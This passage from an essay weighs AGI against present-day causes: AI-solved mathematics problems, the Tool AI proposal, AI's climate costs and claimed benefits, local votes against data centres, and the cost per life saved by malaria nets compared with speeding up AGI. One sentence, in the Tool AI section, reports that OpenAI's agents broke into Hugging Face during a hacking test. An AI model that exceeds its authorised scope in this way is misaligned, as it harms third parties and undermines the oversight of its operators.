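Some of the proofs also used old ideas in surprising places. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer notes that OpenAI's solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart" both used a method he had brought from one branch of mathematics into another. He called the solutions deeply creative. Another mathematician, Tim Santens, had thought one of the results was "complete science fiction".

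Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate that each result cost $100 to $1,000 in computing. If failed attempts cost the same, OpenAI spent $400,000 to $4 million on all 4,000 problems. Bringing one drug to market costs about $2.6 billion, according to ProMarket, and most of that goes to clinical trials, including the ones that fail.

Mathematics is the most favorable field for AI because it requires almost nothing but thinking. Proving a theorem doesn't take patients, factories or votes. A model can try an idea, find the mistake and start again within minutes, while Insilico must wait until 2029 to learn whether its drug works. A wrong proof harms nobody, and a computer can often catch the error. Mathematicians also agree on what would count as a solution, while people in a dispute over land or taxes rarely do.

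The results strongly support one part of the Hail Mary case. Where a lack of intelligence had held back progress, AI cheaply solved problems that the best researchers had failed to solve for decades. This makes Amodei's hope of fitting a century of biology into a decade easier to believe for the parts of biology that consist of having ideas, but it is much weaker evidence about experiments and trials.

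In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) writes that he knows of no direct practical use for any of the October results, but that people who dwell on this misunderstand how mathematics eventually helps the rest of science. Prime numbers are an example that supports his view, since mathematicians studied them for more than two thousand years before anyone used them to protect bank transfers. But such a long delay is also a reason not to expect the Riemann hypothesis to help poor families soon.

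Counting discoveries can also exaggerate progress. *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) found that the number of new mathematics papers had doubled in some areas in less than a year, but that their value was hard to measure. In computer security, people have found many more software flaws since AI began to help, though the increase has been smaller for more severe flaws. The number of flaws that attackers exploit has grown much more slowly than the number found.

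### Specialised tools instead of AGI

If specialised AI can provide most of these gains, people could have the benefits without the dangers of AGI. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, makes this case in *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025). He describes AGI as a combination of autonomy, generality and intelligence, each at or above the level of the most capable people. He wants governments to forbid systems that combine all three, using limits on computing power and strict legal liability. He also wants them to encourage "Tool AI", which has at most two of the three at that level.

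Aguirre thinks we would "lose surprisingly little" without AGI. He points out that AlphaFold used about 1/100,000 of the computation that GPT-4 did. In his view, biologists need better tools rather than a million artificial biologists.

| Gain | AI behind it | Type |
|---|---|---|
| A promising lung drug | Insilico's discovery software | Specialised |
| Predicted protein shapes | AlphaFold | Specialised |
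| Finding poor people in Togo | Models of phone and satellite data | Specialised |
| Better clinic notes in Kenya | GPT-4o | General, with a clinician in charge |
| Better English in Nigeria | GPT-4 | General, with a teacher in the room |
| Mathematical proofs | Unreleased OpenAI and Anthropic models | General, with varying human help |

None of these gains needed AGI, and the ones closest to new medicines came from specialised systems, as Aguirre would expect. But half of the gains came from general-purpose models, including the mathematical results, which are by far the most impressive. A rule that allowed only narrow tools like AlphaFold would have prevented that half.

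Aguirre's proposal would still allow a general model that answers questions while a person decides what to do, so the clinic assistant and the tutor would be permitted. The mathematical models are a harder case because they are general and extremely capable, and only their limited autonomy would keep them within the rules. Aguirre admits that pushing generality, capability or autonomy very hard tends to increase the other two, and that a very general and capable system may be hard to keep from becoming autonomous. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face when they were supposed to be taking a hacking test. Regulators would need to allow some of the systems that the leading companies already build, prohibit others, and check that everyone complied.

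He also accepts that cures would take longer without AGI, which he calls "a real cost", but replies that a safe AGI could still come later and almost everyone would share in its benefits. That is true of a delay of a year or two, but over several decades a large share of the people now alive would die, and those with diseases such as pulmonary fibrosis could die much sooner.

The size of the loss depends on what AGI would add to existing tools. Specialised AI has already made discovery quick for drugs like rentosertib, so most further time savings would have to come from the nine years after discovery. AGI might shorten trials in the ways Amodei hopes, though people could try those with today's AI. It could add more by working out what causes a disease, so that fewer drugs fail. If 80 percent of drugs passed Phase 2 instead of 40 percent, and success rates in later stages stayed the same,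 the same number of candidates would yield twice as many medicines. Jayanth, in *How Successful Are AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials?*, sees reason to think AI can improve results in the later phases, and many companies are working on this with specialised tools. Nobody has yet shown that such tools can improve those results, or that doing so would require AGI.

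## Climate change as a test case

Building AGI adds to climate change, which is not true of problems such as malaria or Alzheimer's disease. The data centres that train and run AI use a lot of electricity, much of it from coal and gas. People who expect AI to solve climate change are therefore accepting more emissions now in the hope of larger cuts later.

In October 2024, an interviewer asked Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, whether the world could meet both AI's energy needs and its climate goals. According to ITPro's *‘We're not going to hit the climate goals anyway’*, he thought people would miss the goals anyway because they lacked the organisation to meet them. "I'd rather bet on AI solving the problem than constraining it," he said. He expected better batteries and more efficient power lines to help a little, but thought AI's energy needs would far exceed the savings.

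### The case for the bet

Schmidt gave few reasons for his view, but there is a respectable argument for it. The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, put data centres' emissions at 180 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, about 0.4 percent of the world total of 41.6 billion, according to The Star's *AI surge to double data centre electricity demand by 2030* (2025). Closing every data centre would barely slow global warming, and it would shut down computers that banks and hospitals use. If AI could cut the world's emissions by 1 percent, it would save more than twice what data centres emit.

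Technology companies are also wealthy buyers of new kinds of clean power. They signed about 40 percent of all corporate contracts to buy renewable electricity in 2025, according to the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*. Their conditional deals with developers of small nuclear reactors grew from 25 gigawatts at the end of 2024 to 45 gigawatts in 2026. The investor Andrew Beebe, in Heatmap's *The Future Climate Benefits of AI Are Worth the Risks* (2026), supports the bet even though he considers the building boom's carbon emissions a worse problem than its expense.

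This version of the argument risks a small amount of extra warming for a fair chance of a larger gain, so it is not a Hail Mary. It also doesn't depend on Schmidt's claim that the climate goals are out of reach. How far a climate goal is missed matters, unlike the margin of a lost football game, because 2°C of warming would do much less harm than 3°C.

### Marcus's objections

In *Eric Schmidt's Risky Bet on AI and Climate Change*, the scientist and entrepreneur Gary Marcus notes that Schmidt has a large stake in AI companies. Marcus also thinks AI's energy use is already doing harm, while nearly all its benefits are still only promised. His most important objection is that Schmidt fails to distinguish between different kinds of AI. Generative AI, which produces text, images and video, uses most of the power, while the systems most likely to help the climate are specialised and much cheaper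 to run. Marcus would prefer to move money from chatbots to those systems, and he thinks society should have a vote on a bet of this size.

Some of Marcus's objections now look weaker. He doubted that generative AI would help much when it couldn't reason reliably about river-crossing puzzles, but such systems have since proved famous theorems. He also warned that larger models could increase environmental harm by many orders of magnitude. Data centres' electricity use rose by 17 percent in 2025, which is fast but far below that. His point about different kinds of AI remains more convincing, because a proof of the Riemann hypothesis doesn't cut emissions.

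### What data centres use and emit

Data centres used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025 and will use about 950 in 2030, or 3 percent of the world's electricity, according to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. The energy needed for a given AI task has fallen at least tenfold a year. But people are using AI more, and making a video or running an agent can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple text answer.

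The IEA expects data centres to emit about 350 million tonnes a year by 2035, roughly 2 percent of emissions from electricity. In *The AI Climate Hoax*, the energy analyst Ketan Joshi (2026) cites a much higher forecast from Bloomberg's energy researchers, who expect data centres to raise the power sector's emissions by 10 percent over a decade, or around 1.5 billion tonnes a year. The difference depends on how many data centres companies build and what powers them. Rather than wait for a grid connection, some developers in the United States plan to burn gas on site. The IEA thinks 15 to 27 gigawatts of such plants could be running by 2030, mostly in America.

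AI is responsible for only part of these totals, since data centres also store files and stream films. One estimate that Joshi cites puts AI's own emissions in 2025 at between 33 and 80 million tonnes, at most 0.2 percent of the world total. The range is wide because the companies don't publish separate figures for AI. They say that AI is a main reason their energy use is growing, and most of the big companies are getting further from their own climate targets. Google's emissions in 2024 were more than 50 percent higher than five years earlier, although Beebe thinks it has worked harder than its peers to find clean power.

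### What AI might save

*Green and intelligent*, by the economist Nicholas Stern, Romani and colleagues (2025), gives the most detailed estimate of the benefits. They calculate that AI could cut emissions by 3.2 to 5.4 billion tonnes a year by 2035 in just three sectors, while all data centres would add 0.4 to 1.6 billion.

| Sector | Yearly saving by 2035 (billion tonnes) | What AI would do | What else has to happen |
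|---|---|---|---|
| Power | 1.8 | Forecast supply and demand so that grids get more from solar and wind | Grid operators adopt it and share data |
| Meat and dairy | 0.9 to 3.0 | Find proteins for tastier and cheaper substitutes | People eat them |
| Cars | 0.5 to 0.6 | Organise shared rides, find cheaper batteries, choose sites for chargers | People share cars and buy electric ones |

Stern and colleagues estimated how fast people would take up a product by rating its price, appeal and ease of access on a five-step scale. They matched the ratings to a curve based on earlier technologies, which spread slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again. They then judged how far AI would improve the ratings by 2035 and read the new market share off the curve. The result depends heavily on those judgements. In the most hopeful case, they assume AI makes meat and dairy substitutes as cheap as meat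 and dairy and improves their taste, so their market share reaches 27 to 50 percent instead of 8 to 14 percent. That case accounts for more than half of the 5.4 billion tonnes.

For power, they assume AI could raise the output of existing solar panels and wind turbines by up to 20 percent. AI can't increase the amount of sunlight, so much of the gain would have to come from electricity that grids now waste. If a grid wastes 5 percent of its solar power, eliminating that waste would raise output by only about 5 percent.

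Even so, if data centres emit as much in 2035 as the IEA expects, AI would need to achieve only about a ninth of the lower estimate of savings to offset those emissions that year.

The IEA estimates that well-documented uses of AI, such as running factories more efficiently, could together save 13 exajoules of energy by 2035, or 3 percent of what the world's consumers use. That is almost four times the electricity that data centres will need in 2030. But the energy companies that would have to adopt AI often lack staff with digital skills, and their data is scattered or private.

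Both estimates leave out a possible rebound, in which people use more energy because AI makes them richer or makes energy cheaper to use. The IEA calculates that faster economic growth from AI could raise world energy demand by 1 to 4 percent in 2035, which might cancel most or all of the saving. It adds that energy policy and technology will affect demand much more than this extra growth will.

There is less evidence about materials. Stern and colleagues mention GNoME, a specialised Google DeepMind system that has predicted more than two million crystal structures, some of which might make better batteries or solar panels. They don't estimate how much carbon this would save, and most of the crystals have not been made.

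None of these figures assumes AGI. Stern and colleagues deliberately considered AI only in its current form, and the IEA counted uses that already exist. Their work supports spreading today's tools faster, but it can't show that building AGI sooner would help the climate. An advocate can reply that AGI would cut emissions much more. That may be true, but nobody has a method for estimating how much.

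### Grading the claims

Joshi examined 154 claims that AI reduces emissions. They came from eight sources, including IEA chapters, the paper by Stern and colleagues, and documents from Google and Microsoft. For each claim, he recorded the type of AI involved and the evidence offered.

Only four claims, or 3 percent, concerned general tools such as ChatGPT or Microsoft's Copilot, and all four came from a 2023 Microsoft report. One was that Copilot helps programmers write code faster, which might help the climate if they work on climate problems. Joshi found no case where such a tool had led to a large, verifiable cut in emissions.

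| Evidence offered | Share of the 154 claims |
|---|---|
| Published academic research | 26% |
| Company publications | 29% |
| Media, charities, institutions or unpublished papers | 8% |
| None | 36% |

Some individual cases are worse than the averages. Google had often said that AI could cut world emissions by 5 to 10 percent by 2030. Joshi traced this to a 2021 blog post by a consulting firm, based on its experience with clients. The IEA's source for a claim that AI could avoid up to half of building material waste was the website of a company that sells cost estimates. Google also wrote that its solar mapping tool would help partners avoid 6 million tonnes of emissions, 6,000 times what running the tool emitted. The 6 million tonnes were the whole benefit of the solar panels, many of which people might have installed without the tool.

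Companies defended their methods, according to National Herald's *Report questions Big Tech claims that AI can help fight climate change*. Joshi admits that Google worded the solar claim carefully. His analysis also has weaknesses. Campaign groups commissioned it, according to e-mc2.gr's *Claims that AI can help fix climate dismissed as greenwashing*. He counted generative models built for a narrow purpose as "traditional" AI, which makes the line between traditional and generative AI look clearer than it is. He also counted claims rather than tonnes of emissions, so a very effective use would count the same as a trivial one. A claim without a citation may still be true.

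He goes too far in concluding that there is no credible basis for thinking AI's benefits will outweigh its harm. He did not grade the models behind the largest estimates, and he accepts that some of the 154 claims describe real, measured cuts. But he shows that companies can't use the benefits of specialised AI to excuse the emissions of chatbots, because people could have specialised AI without chatbots. General models may yet help by running experiments or designing materials, in which case the benefits and the emissions would be harder to separate.

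### Repaying a decade of emissions

Carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries, so warming depends on the total amount people have ever emitted. The world warms by about 0.45°C for every trillion tonnes, according to the UN's climate science panel. If people emit more now, they must emit less later or remove carbon from the air to end up with the same warming.

Suppose data centres' emissions rise steadily from 180 to 350 million tonnes a year over ten years. They would emit 2.7 billion tonnes in that time, about as much as the world emits in 24 days. To offset this over the next fifteen years, AI would have to cut other emissions by about 530 million tonnes a year, with 180 million making up for the past decade and 350 million covering the data centres' continuing emissions. If data centres' emissions rise instead to 1.6 billion tonnes a year, the top of Stern and colleagues' range, AI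 would have to cut 2.2 billion tonnes a year. Stern and colleagues expect AI to cut only slightly more than that in power and cars combined.

Building AI directly adds fairly little to emissions on the IEA's figures and a lot on the highest estimates. Postponing other cuts in the expectation that AI will solve the problem would add far more. Ines, the trustee who wanted to end the malaria grant, might take this approach to the climate. In the first column below, the world cuts its emissions by a further billion tonnes every year. In the other two, it waits ten years for AI.

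| Billion tonnes of carbon dioxide | Start cutting now | Wait, then catch up | Wait, then cut at the ordinary pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emissions today | 41.6 | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| In year 10 | 31.6 | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| In year 25 | 16.6 | 1.0 | 26.6 |
| Total over 25 years | 715 | 715 | 920 |

By year 10, the waiting world has emitted an extra 55 billion tonnes, about 20 times what the data centres emit by the IEA's figures. To catch up, it must cut emissions 2.7 times as fast as the other world for fifteen years, until they almost reach zero. If AI doesn't make those cuts possible, the extra warming by year 25 is about 0.09°C, and it keeps growing. Someone can therefore share Schmidt's preference for not constraining AI and still think it reckless to relax other climate policies.

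### Technology or politics

Schmidt blamed the missed goals on a lack of organisation, not a lack of inventions. If he is right, AI would have to help people organise, or make clean technology so cheap that they needed less organisation.

Much of the evidence suggests that existing technology could do a lot more. Stern and colleagues expect AI to have little effect on how many solar panels and wind turbines people install, because these are already cheap and attractive. They note that Africa has about 60 percent of the world's best places for solar power but received less than 2 percent of clean energy investment in 2023. Better panels would help, but the continent mainly needs cheaper loans. John Sterman and others at MIT Sloan added AI's energy use, economic effects and possible breakthroughs to a climate simulator. Sterman concluded that AI by itself "does not solve, and may worsen the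 climate problem" and that people need sound policies.

Jacobin's *Could AI Fix Climate Change?* (2026), a reply to similar hopes from Nvidia's Jensen Huang, argues that AI must come under public control before it could solve the problem. The political obstacles don't show that public control is necessary. A government could tax carbon or require clean power without owning any AI, and private companies made solar panels cheap.

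Advocates have a stronger case about the longer term. Stern and colleagues point out that the IEA has estimated that almost half of the cuts needed to reach net zero by 2050 would come from technologies that were still prototypes or demonstrations. The IEA lowered that share to about 35 percent in 2023 as some of these products reached the market, but it is still large. Clean steel, cement and long-distance flight need inventions that AI could speed up.

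A fusion reactor would produce power by joining light atoms, without emitting carbon dioxide. Suppose an AGI perfected the design in 2030, and engineers needed eight years to build and test the first plant. At today's rate, people would emit another 500 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide between the start of 2027 and the end of 2038, enough for about 0.2°C of warming. Engineers would then still have to build thousands of plants.

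Materials research could help sooner by making batteries cheaper, because factories already make batteries and customers already want them. Like solar panels, cheaper batteries can spread even where voters don't care about the climate. This is probably the best of the three hopes, and researchers are already using specialised AI to pursue it.

Carbon removal machines, which take carbon dioxide out of the air, matter most to Schmidt's bet because they could undo earlier emissions. But they produce little that anyone wants to buy, so governments would probably have to pay for them. At $100 a tonne, well below today's typical price, removing the extra 55 billion tonnes emitted in the waiting world would cost $5.5 trillion. If AI cut the price to $20 a tonne, the cost would fall to $1.1 trillion, and governments would find it easier to agree on who pays.

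### Whether AGI could come in time

Hattiangadi, Dubhashi and colleagues (2026) are much more sceptical in *Good News and Bad News About AGI and Climate Change*. They argue that companies have no basis for expecting AGI soon, so the chance that it will destroy humanity is minuscule. They think the race to build it is the greater danger, because its energy use could bring forward a tipping point, a level of warming that sets off catastrophic and irreversible changes.

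Their argument that AGI almost certainly won't arrive is weak. They point out that nobody has a precise plan for building it, and ask why machines should work out how to do so if people can't. But the lack of a plan justifies only uncertainty. And AI has already solved mathematical problems that people had failed to solve for more than a century, so human failure is poor evidence that machines will fail.

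They also overstate AI's energy use, writing that it will reach 3 percent of global consumption by 2030. The IEA's 3 percent figure is the share of global electricity that all data centres would use, including those not running AI. Data centres would account for less than 1 percent of all the energy used by end users.

Their argument about timing is better. They cite a UN report's projection that warming will pass 1.5°C and could reach 2.8°C by the end of the century. People must cut emissions by 18 percent before 2030, they write, to keep a slim chance of avoiding catastrophe. Even an AGI that arrived next year could hardly rebuild enough power stations by then. If a tipping point is near, a desperate bet on AGI would help only if it succeeded in time, while known measures such as replacing coal plants can start now.

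### The votes against data centres

Marcus wanted society to have a vote, and in November 2026 some American towns and counties voted on data centres. Trapnell (2026), in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*, counted 41 local measures, 21 of them in Ohio. Voters favoured restriction in all but one, in Harwood, North Dakota, where they rejected extra reviews of industrial projects. Some Ohio towns banned data centres outright, while others banned only those using more than 25 megawatts. A Wisconsin community voted to require voter approval for any development costing over $450 million.

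*Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) reports that 77 percent of voters across the measures opposed data centres. The result is lopsided partly because of where the votes took place, since citizens' initiatives put more than half of the measures on the ballot. But opposition is common elsewhere too. In a poll the month before, 71 percent of Ohioans supported a temporary ban on building new data centres.

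People complained about electricity bills, water, noise and air pollution. Few of these votes seem to have been mainly about global warming, and none was on AGI. An organiser in Florida told Mahoney that utility bills and data centres came up at almost every door. Data centres can raise electricity prices where supply is tight, though the IEA thinks good planning can prevent this. Mahoney adds that companies are more likely to build them near communities of color, whose residents have fought for decades for a say over polluting industry. Even if AI eventually cuts the world's emissions, people who live near data centres are harmed more than most of those who would benefit.

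The bans may do little for the climate, because a company that can't build in Ohio can build somewhere else. In Armstrong County, Texas, Google is working with a developer on a gas plant of nearly one gigawatt to power a single data centre campus. A national rule requiring new data centres to supply their own clean power would prevent such plants, but it would not address the noise or water use that many of these voters also objected to.

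## Where the next dollar does most good

When an Ohio town bans a data centre, the developer builds it somewhere else and doesn't spend the money on malaria nets. So anyone who argues that AGI should come before present problems, or after them, has to identify money, people or electricity that could go to either, and estimate how much good the next dollar would do for each.

### Size, solvability and neglect

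80,000 Hours is a nonprofit that gives career advice. Its method, as described in 80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world’s most pressing problems (and why)*, is to look for problems that are big, solvable and neglected. Researchers often call these qualities importance, tractability and neglectedness. Written as fractions, they multiply to give the marginal value of a dollar:

good per extra dollar = (good done per 1% of the problem solved) × (% of the problem solved per 1% more spending) × (% more spending per extra dollar)

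Suppose a disease kills 100,000 people a year and the world spends $100 million a year fighting it. Solving 1 percent of the problem would save 1,000 lives. Suppose also that each 1 percent increase in spending solves 0.2 percent of the problem. An extra $1 million is a 1 percent increase, so it would save 1,000 × 0.2 × 1 = 200 lives, at $5,000 each. If the world already spent $1 billion and nothing else changed, the same $1 million would be a 0.1 percent increase and would save only 20 lives.

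Tractability is the hardest of the three to measure, and neglect can be misleading without it, because people sometimes ignore a problem that nobody can solve. The method also assumes that early money does more good than later money. That is usually true, but the last few million dollars of a campaign to eradicate a disease may do the most good.

Choices within a cause matter too. 80,000 Hours cites a comparison of health treatments in which the best were about 60 times as cost-effective as the median. Errors in the original analysis had exaggerated the top result, but the same treatments still ranked highest after researchers corrected the errors.

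### What it costs to save a life

GiveWell looks for the charities that do the most good per dollar. Its *Our Top Charities* lists average costs for the four programmes it recommends most highly, and these costs cover grants from 2022 to 2024.

| Programme | Cost per life saved |
|---|---|
| Vitamin A supplements | $3,500 |
| Seasonal medicine to prevent malaria | $4,000 |
| Cash for parents who have their babies vaccinated | $4,500 |
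| Malaria nets | $5,500 |

GiveWell estimated on its podcast that saving a life with vitamin A costs between $1,000 and $8,500, depending on the location.

In May 2026, GiveWell approved $276 million, its largest grant ever, for anti-malaria net campaigns in the Democratic Republic of the Congo from 2027 to 2029. According to GiveWell's *Against Malaria Foundation — ITN Campaigns in DRC in 2027-2029 (May 2026)* (2026), the grant should prevent 67,000 deaths, or one for every $4,100.

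The grant will buy up to 92 million nets, but GiveWell counts only 46 million because it thinks another funder would have paid for the rest. Each additional net therefore costs $6, and it takes about 690 of them to prevent one death.

To estimate the deaths, GiveWell starts with children who have no nets, about 9 in every 1,000 of whom would die of malaria each year in the areas the grant covers. Trials in several countries suggest that a year of effective protection cuts that risk by 24 to 56 percent, which saves between two and five of the nine. GiveWell then allows for wear, because the share of Congolese babies who sleep under a net falls from more than 80 percent just after a campaign to about half after two years and 20 percent after three.

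*The Research behind Our $276 Million Grant for Malaria Nets in DRC* describes how GiveWell used a national household survey to check whether results from other countries hold in Congo. Provinces hand out nets at different times, so the researchers could compare families who lived near each other on opposite sides of a provincial border, where only one side had recently received nets. Fewer children had malaria on the side with new nets, and fewer died. This is good evidence, although GiveWell was checking its own programme and is still reviewing an independent attempt to repeat the analysis.

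Many programmes do more than prevent deaths. GiveWell (2025) gives the example of a donor who might have to choose between preventing two children's deaths from malaria and correcting clubfoot for eight. To compare such benefits, it uses "moral weights", numbers for how much each kind of benefit is worth, and scores every grant against a common benchmark. The Congo grant scores about 16 times the benchmark, with a range of 5.4 to 20.8 times from the 25th to the 75th percentile. If the cost per death prevented changes in inverse proportion to the score, it could easily be as low as $3,200 or as high as $12,200.

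The relevant grant for a new donor is the weakest one GiveWell would still make. In 2025 its grants averaged 16 times the benchmark, but it would consider anything above 8 times (GiveWell 2026). It has since lowered that bar to 6. A grant that just cleared the bar would cost about $11,000 per death prevented if all its benefit came from preventing deaths like those in Congo.

### The money on each side

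Five American technology companies plan to make up to $828 billion in capital investments in 2026, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*. Most of this pays for data centres, chips and other AI infrastructure. Amazon expects to spend $220 billion, Alphabet (Google's parent company) up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion, Meta up to $145 billion and SpaceX up to $88 billion. Spending by the first four has nearly tripled in two years, according to Chang (2026) in *AI spending surge puts tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny*.

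This is only a rough measure of spending on AGI. Many of the data centres will serve today's customers, and the total leaves out salaries and all other companies.

By 80,000 Hours' count, the world's governments together give less than $200 billion a year in development aid. GiveWell's *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026) reports that the organization has directed more than $1 billion to malaria prevention in nineteen years and expects that money to save more than 235,000 lives. The five technology companies spend $1 billion about every 11 hours.

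Aid is also shrinking. Devex's *Aid cuts could lead to millions of deaths by decade’s end* gives estimated falls between 2023 and 2026 of 56 percent in the United States, 39 percent in Britain and 36 percent in Germany. *Impact of two decades of humanitarian and development assistance* (2026) projects what such cuts could do by 2030:

| Scenario | Extra deaths | Likely range | Extra deaths of children under five |
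|---|---|---|---|
| Mild: present trends continue | 9.4 million | 6.2 to 12.6 million | 2.5 million |
| Severe | 22.6 million | 16.3 to 29.3 million | 5.4 million |

ISGlobal, the Barcelona institute behind the study, considers the mild scenario closest to what governments are now doing. The projections are based on a comparison of 93 countries over two decades, in which death rates fell further where aid was higher. Euronews (2026) reports that the researchers credited aid with reducing child mortality by 39 percent and deaths from HIV/AIDS by 70 percent. But donors don't choose countries at random, so some of these gains may have had other causes. Governments may also replace part of the lost aid.

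The estimates also depend heavily on the scenario. A 2025 study projected more than 14 million deaths by 2030 from the American cuts alone, according to Fortune (2025). That is higher than the newer figure for mild cuts by all donors. Even if the newer figure is three times too high, more than three million people will die.

The cuts follow a long decline in which yearly child deaths fell by more than half. According to GiveWell's *Metrics Report 2025*, 4.33 million children under five died in low-income and lower-middle-income countries in 2024. GiveWell calculates that seven-eighths of child deaths in low- and middle-income countries would not happen if children there were as safe as those in rich countries. The mild scenario would add roughly half a million child deaths a year, which could stop or reverse the decline.

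### Whether the money is in competition

Most of the $828 billion was never available for bed nets. The companies are spending it because they expect AI to be profitable, and if they stopped expecting that, they would build something else or return the money to shareholders. Governments cut aid for reasons other than paying for data centres. Britain, for example, cut it to pay for defence.

Governments could still redirect some of the money. A 1 percent tax on the five companies' capital spending would raise about $8 billion, nearly 20 times what GiveWell directed to charities in 2025. But a government willing to spend that much on malaria could also raise it from other taxes, so AI investment doesn't prevent that spending.

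Some other resources are easier to divert:

- *Donations.* A foundation can give the same million dollars to a malaria charity or an AI safety group.
- *Talent.* A gifted statistician can work on child deaths or on AI, and AI companies can pay far more.
- *Electricity.* Data centres can raise bills for people nearby, though this has little to do with malaria in Congo.
- *Political attention.* A parliament has only so many days for debate.

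The AI boom has also brought money to global health. In July 2026 Coefficient Giving, a large American funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, raised its 2026 commitment to GiveWell's recommendations from $175 million to $1 billion. It says in *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) that it did so mainly because it expected much more giving in future, by its main donors and by others. Much of that giving depends on the value of assets it calls "extremely volatile". In *GiveWell just announced the biggest grant in its history* (2026), Jack Lewars, who advises large donors, attributes the new money to an "AI windfall".

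Donors who got rich from AI shares may therefore pay for nets that nobody else would have bought. But they could have much less to give if those shares fall. In one day at the end of October, the companies in the technology-heavy Nasdaq 100 lost more than $1 trillion in value, partly because investors worried about AI spending.

### What an extra billion would do for AGI

A philanthropist could spend $1 billion to bring AGI closer. The five companies spend $828 billion a year. If AGI requires a fixed total amount of spending and every dollar counts equally, an extra $1 billion would bring it forward by 1/828 of a year, or a little under half a day.

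If AGI prevented every death in the world from the moment it arrived, the gift would save about 75,000 people at $13,000 each, using Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day. That is about three times the cost of saving a life through the Congo grant, but only slightly more than the $11,000 for a grant that barely clears GiveWell's bar. On these assumptions, speeding up AGI would therefore be a fairly good use of money.

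Less generous assumptions raise the cost quickly. The table adds them one at a time.

| Assumption | Cost per death prevented |
|---|---|
| AGI is certain to work and ends all death at once | $13,000 |
| The extra money does half as much as the average dollar | $27,000 |
| AGI has only a 50% chance of working | $53,000 |
| At first, it prevents only half of all deaths | $107,000 |

The second assumption allows for diminishing returns. Chip factories are already busy and top researchers already have jobs, so part of any new money would only raise prices and salaries. A gift might also replace money that investors would have put in anyway.

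But in one way the first estimate may be unfair to AGI. If only a tenth of the companies' spending brings AGI closer, and a donor could put the whole $1 billion into that tenth, it would bring AGI forward by more than four days. The cost would then fall to about $1,300 per death prevented, well below the cost of nets. But the donor would have to find valuable research that some of the richest companies in the world had overlooked, even though they stand to make a fortune from it. That is possible, but it is a poor assumption.

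Hurrying also leaves less time to make AGI safe. In Bostrom's basic model, people launch AGI when the risk that it kills everyone has fallen to about 19 percent, and safety research is still cutting that risk by a tenth each year. Losing half a day of research at that point would raise the risk by about one in 44,000. With eight billion people alive, that is more than 180,000 deaths on average, over twice as many as the gift would prevent. At the same rate of progress, the gift would prevent more deaths than it causes only if the risk were already below about 8 percent.

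### Counting years of life

Most people who die are old, but malaria mostly kills small children. If AGI cures diseases but doesn't stop ageing, the average person it saves might live another 15 years. At $13,000 a person, each year of life costs about $890. A Congolese child saved from malaria might live another 60 years, so at $4,100 a child, each year costs about $69. Measured in years of life, nets do 13 times as much good per dollar as AGI, compared with three times when measured in lives saved.

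Advocates of AGI will reply that it should also end ageing. Bostrom assumes people would then live another 1,400 years on average. On that assumption, and if AGI is certain to work, each year of life costs less than $10, which looks far better than $69.

But the comparison leaves out what AGI would do for the child. Say there is a 30 percent chance that AGI arrives in her lifetime, goes well and gives her those 1,400 years. This adds 420 years to her expected 60, for a total of 480, and lowers the cost of the nets to about $9 per year of life. If AGI has the same 30 percent chance of working for the people whom the $1 billion gift is supposed to save, each of them gains 420 years on average, at about $32 per year of life.

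The promise of a very long life hardly changes which option is better, because someone who dies of malaria in 2028 and someone who dies of cancer the day before AGI arrives both miss the same 1,400 years. The better option is still the one that costs less for each person kept alive until AGI.

Unequal access could change this, because a child in rural Congo is less likely to get a new treatment than a patient in Zurich. If the gift saves people who each have a 30 percent chance of the long life, the nets remain the better buy as long as the child's chance is above about 5 percent.

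The extra 420 years also depend on counting a year in the distant future as much as a year now. At the 3 percent discount rate Bostrom uses in one of his tables, the chance of a much longer life adds only about a year and a half to the value of saving the child. Either way, nets are an excellent purchase for the first 60 years alone.

### If AGI is near

Some people, but not all, now expect advanced AI sooner than they used to. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier in the year, he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. AI's rapid progress in mathematics was a major reason for the change.

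Later that month, in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, the researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20 percent chance that AI would set off explosive progress and surpass every human expert before 2029. His median date for the automation of all work is 2040. Both men follow the subject closely and have seen the same mathematical results. A donor would be unwise to stake everything on either date.

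People who expect superintelligence soon sometimes ask why anyone still gives money to fight malaria, since AI will end it. They often add that donors should pay for safety research, because superintelligence might kill everyone or help a dictator rule the world. But if those risks are serious enough to justify safety research, donors can't count on AI to end malaria. Safety research may still do more good than bed nets, but the case for it has to rest on those risks rather than on the expectation that AI will end malaria.

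If AGI is close, giving that produces benefits later loses more of its value than giving that helps soon. The Congo nets will do nearly all their good by 2030 or soon after, so an early AGI would hardly reduce their value. By contrast, a hypothetical research programme would produce a new malaria vaccine in 2042 and save 200,000 children over the following decades. If there is a 50 percent chance that AGI will have ended malaria by then, the expected number of children saved falls to 100,000. Training doctors and building universities lose value in the same way, although they would still matter if AGI came late or its benefits didn't reach the poor.

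If AGI is near, donors also have a reason not to save their money for later. Suppose a foundation has $10 million and can save a life for $5,000. If it spends the money now, it saves 2,000 people. If it invests the money for 15 years at 5 percent a year above inflation, it will have about $21 million, enough to save nearly 4,200 people at the same price. But AGI may have ended the need by then. If the chance of that is 60 percent, waiting saves fewer than 1,700 people on average. The two plans save the same number of people on average when the chance is about 52 percent.

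A foundation that trusts Patel's forecast should probably spend now. The choice is closer under Erdil's forecast, because there is only an even chance that AI will have automated all work in 15 years, and malaria could persist even if it has. But the cost of saving a life is likely to rise as other donors fund the cheapest programmes, which favours spending now under either forecast.

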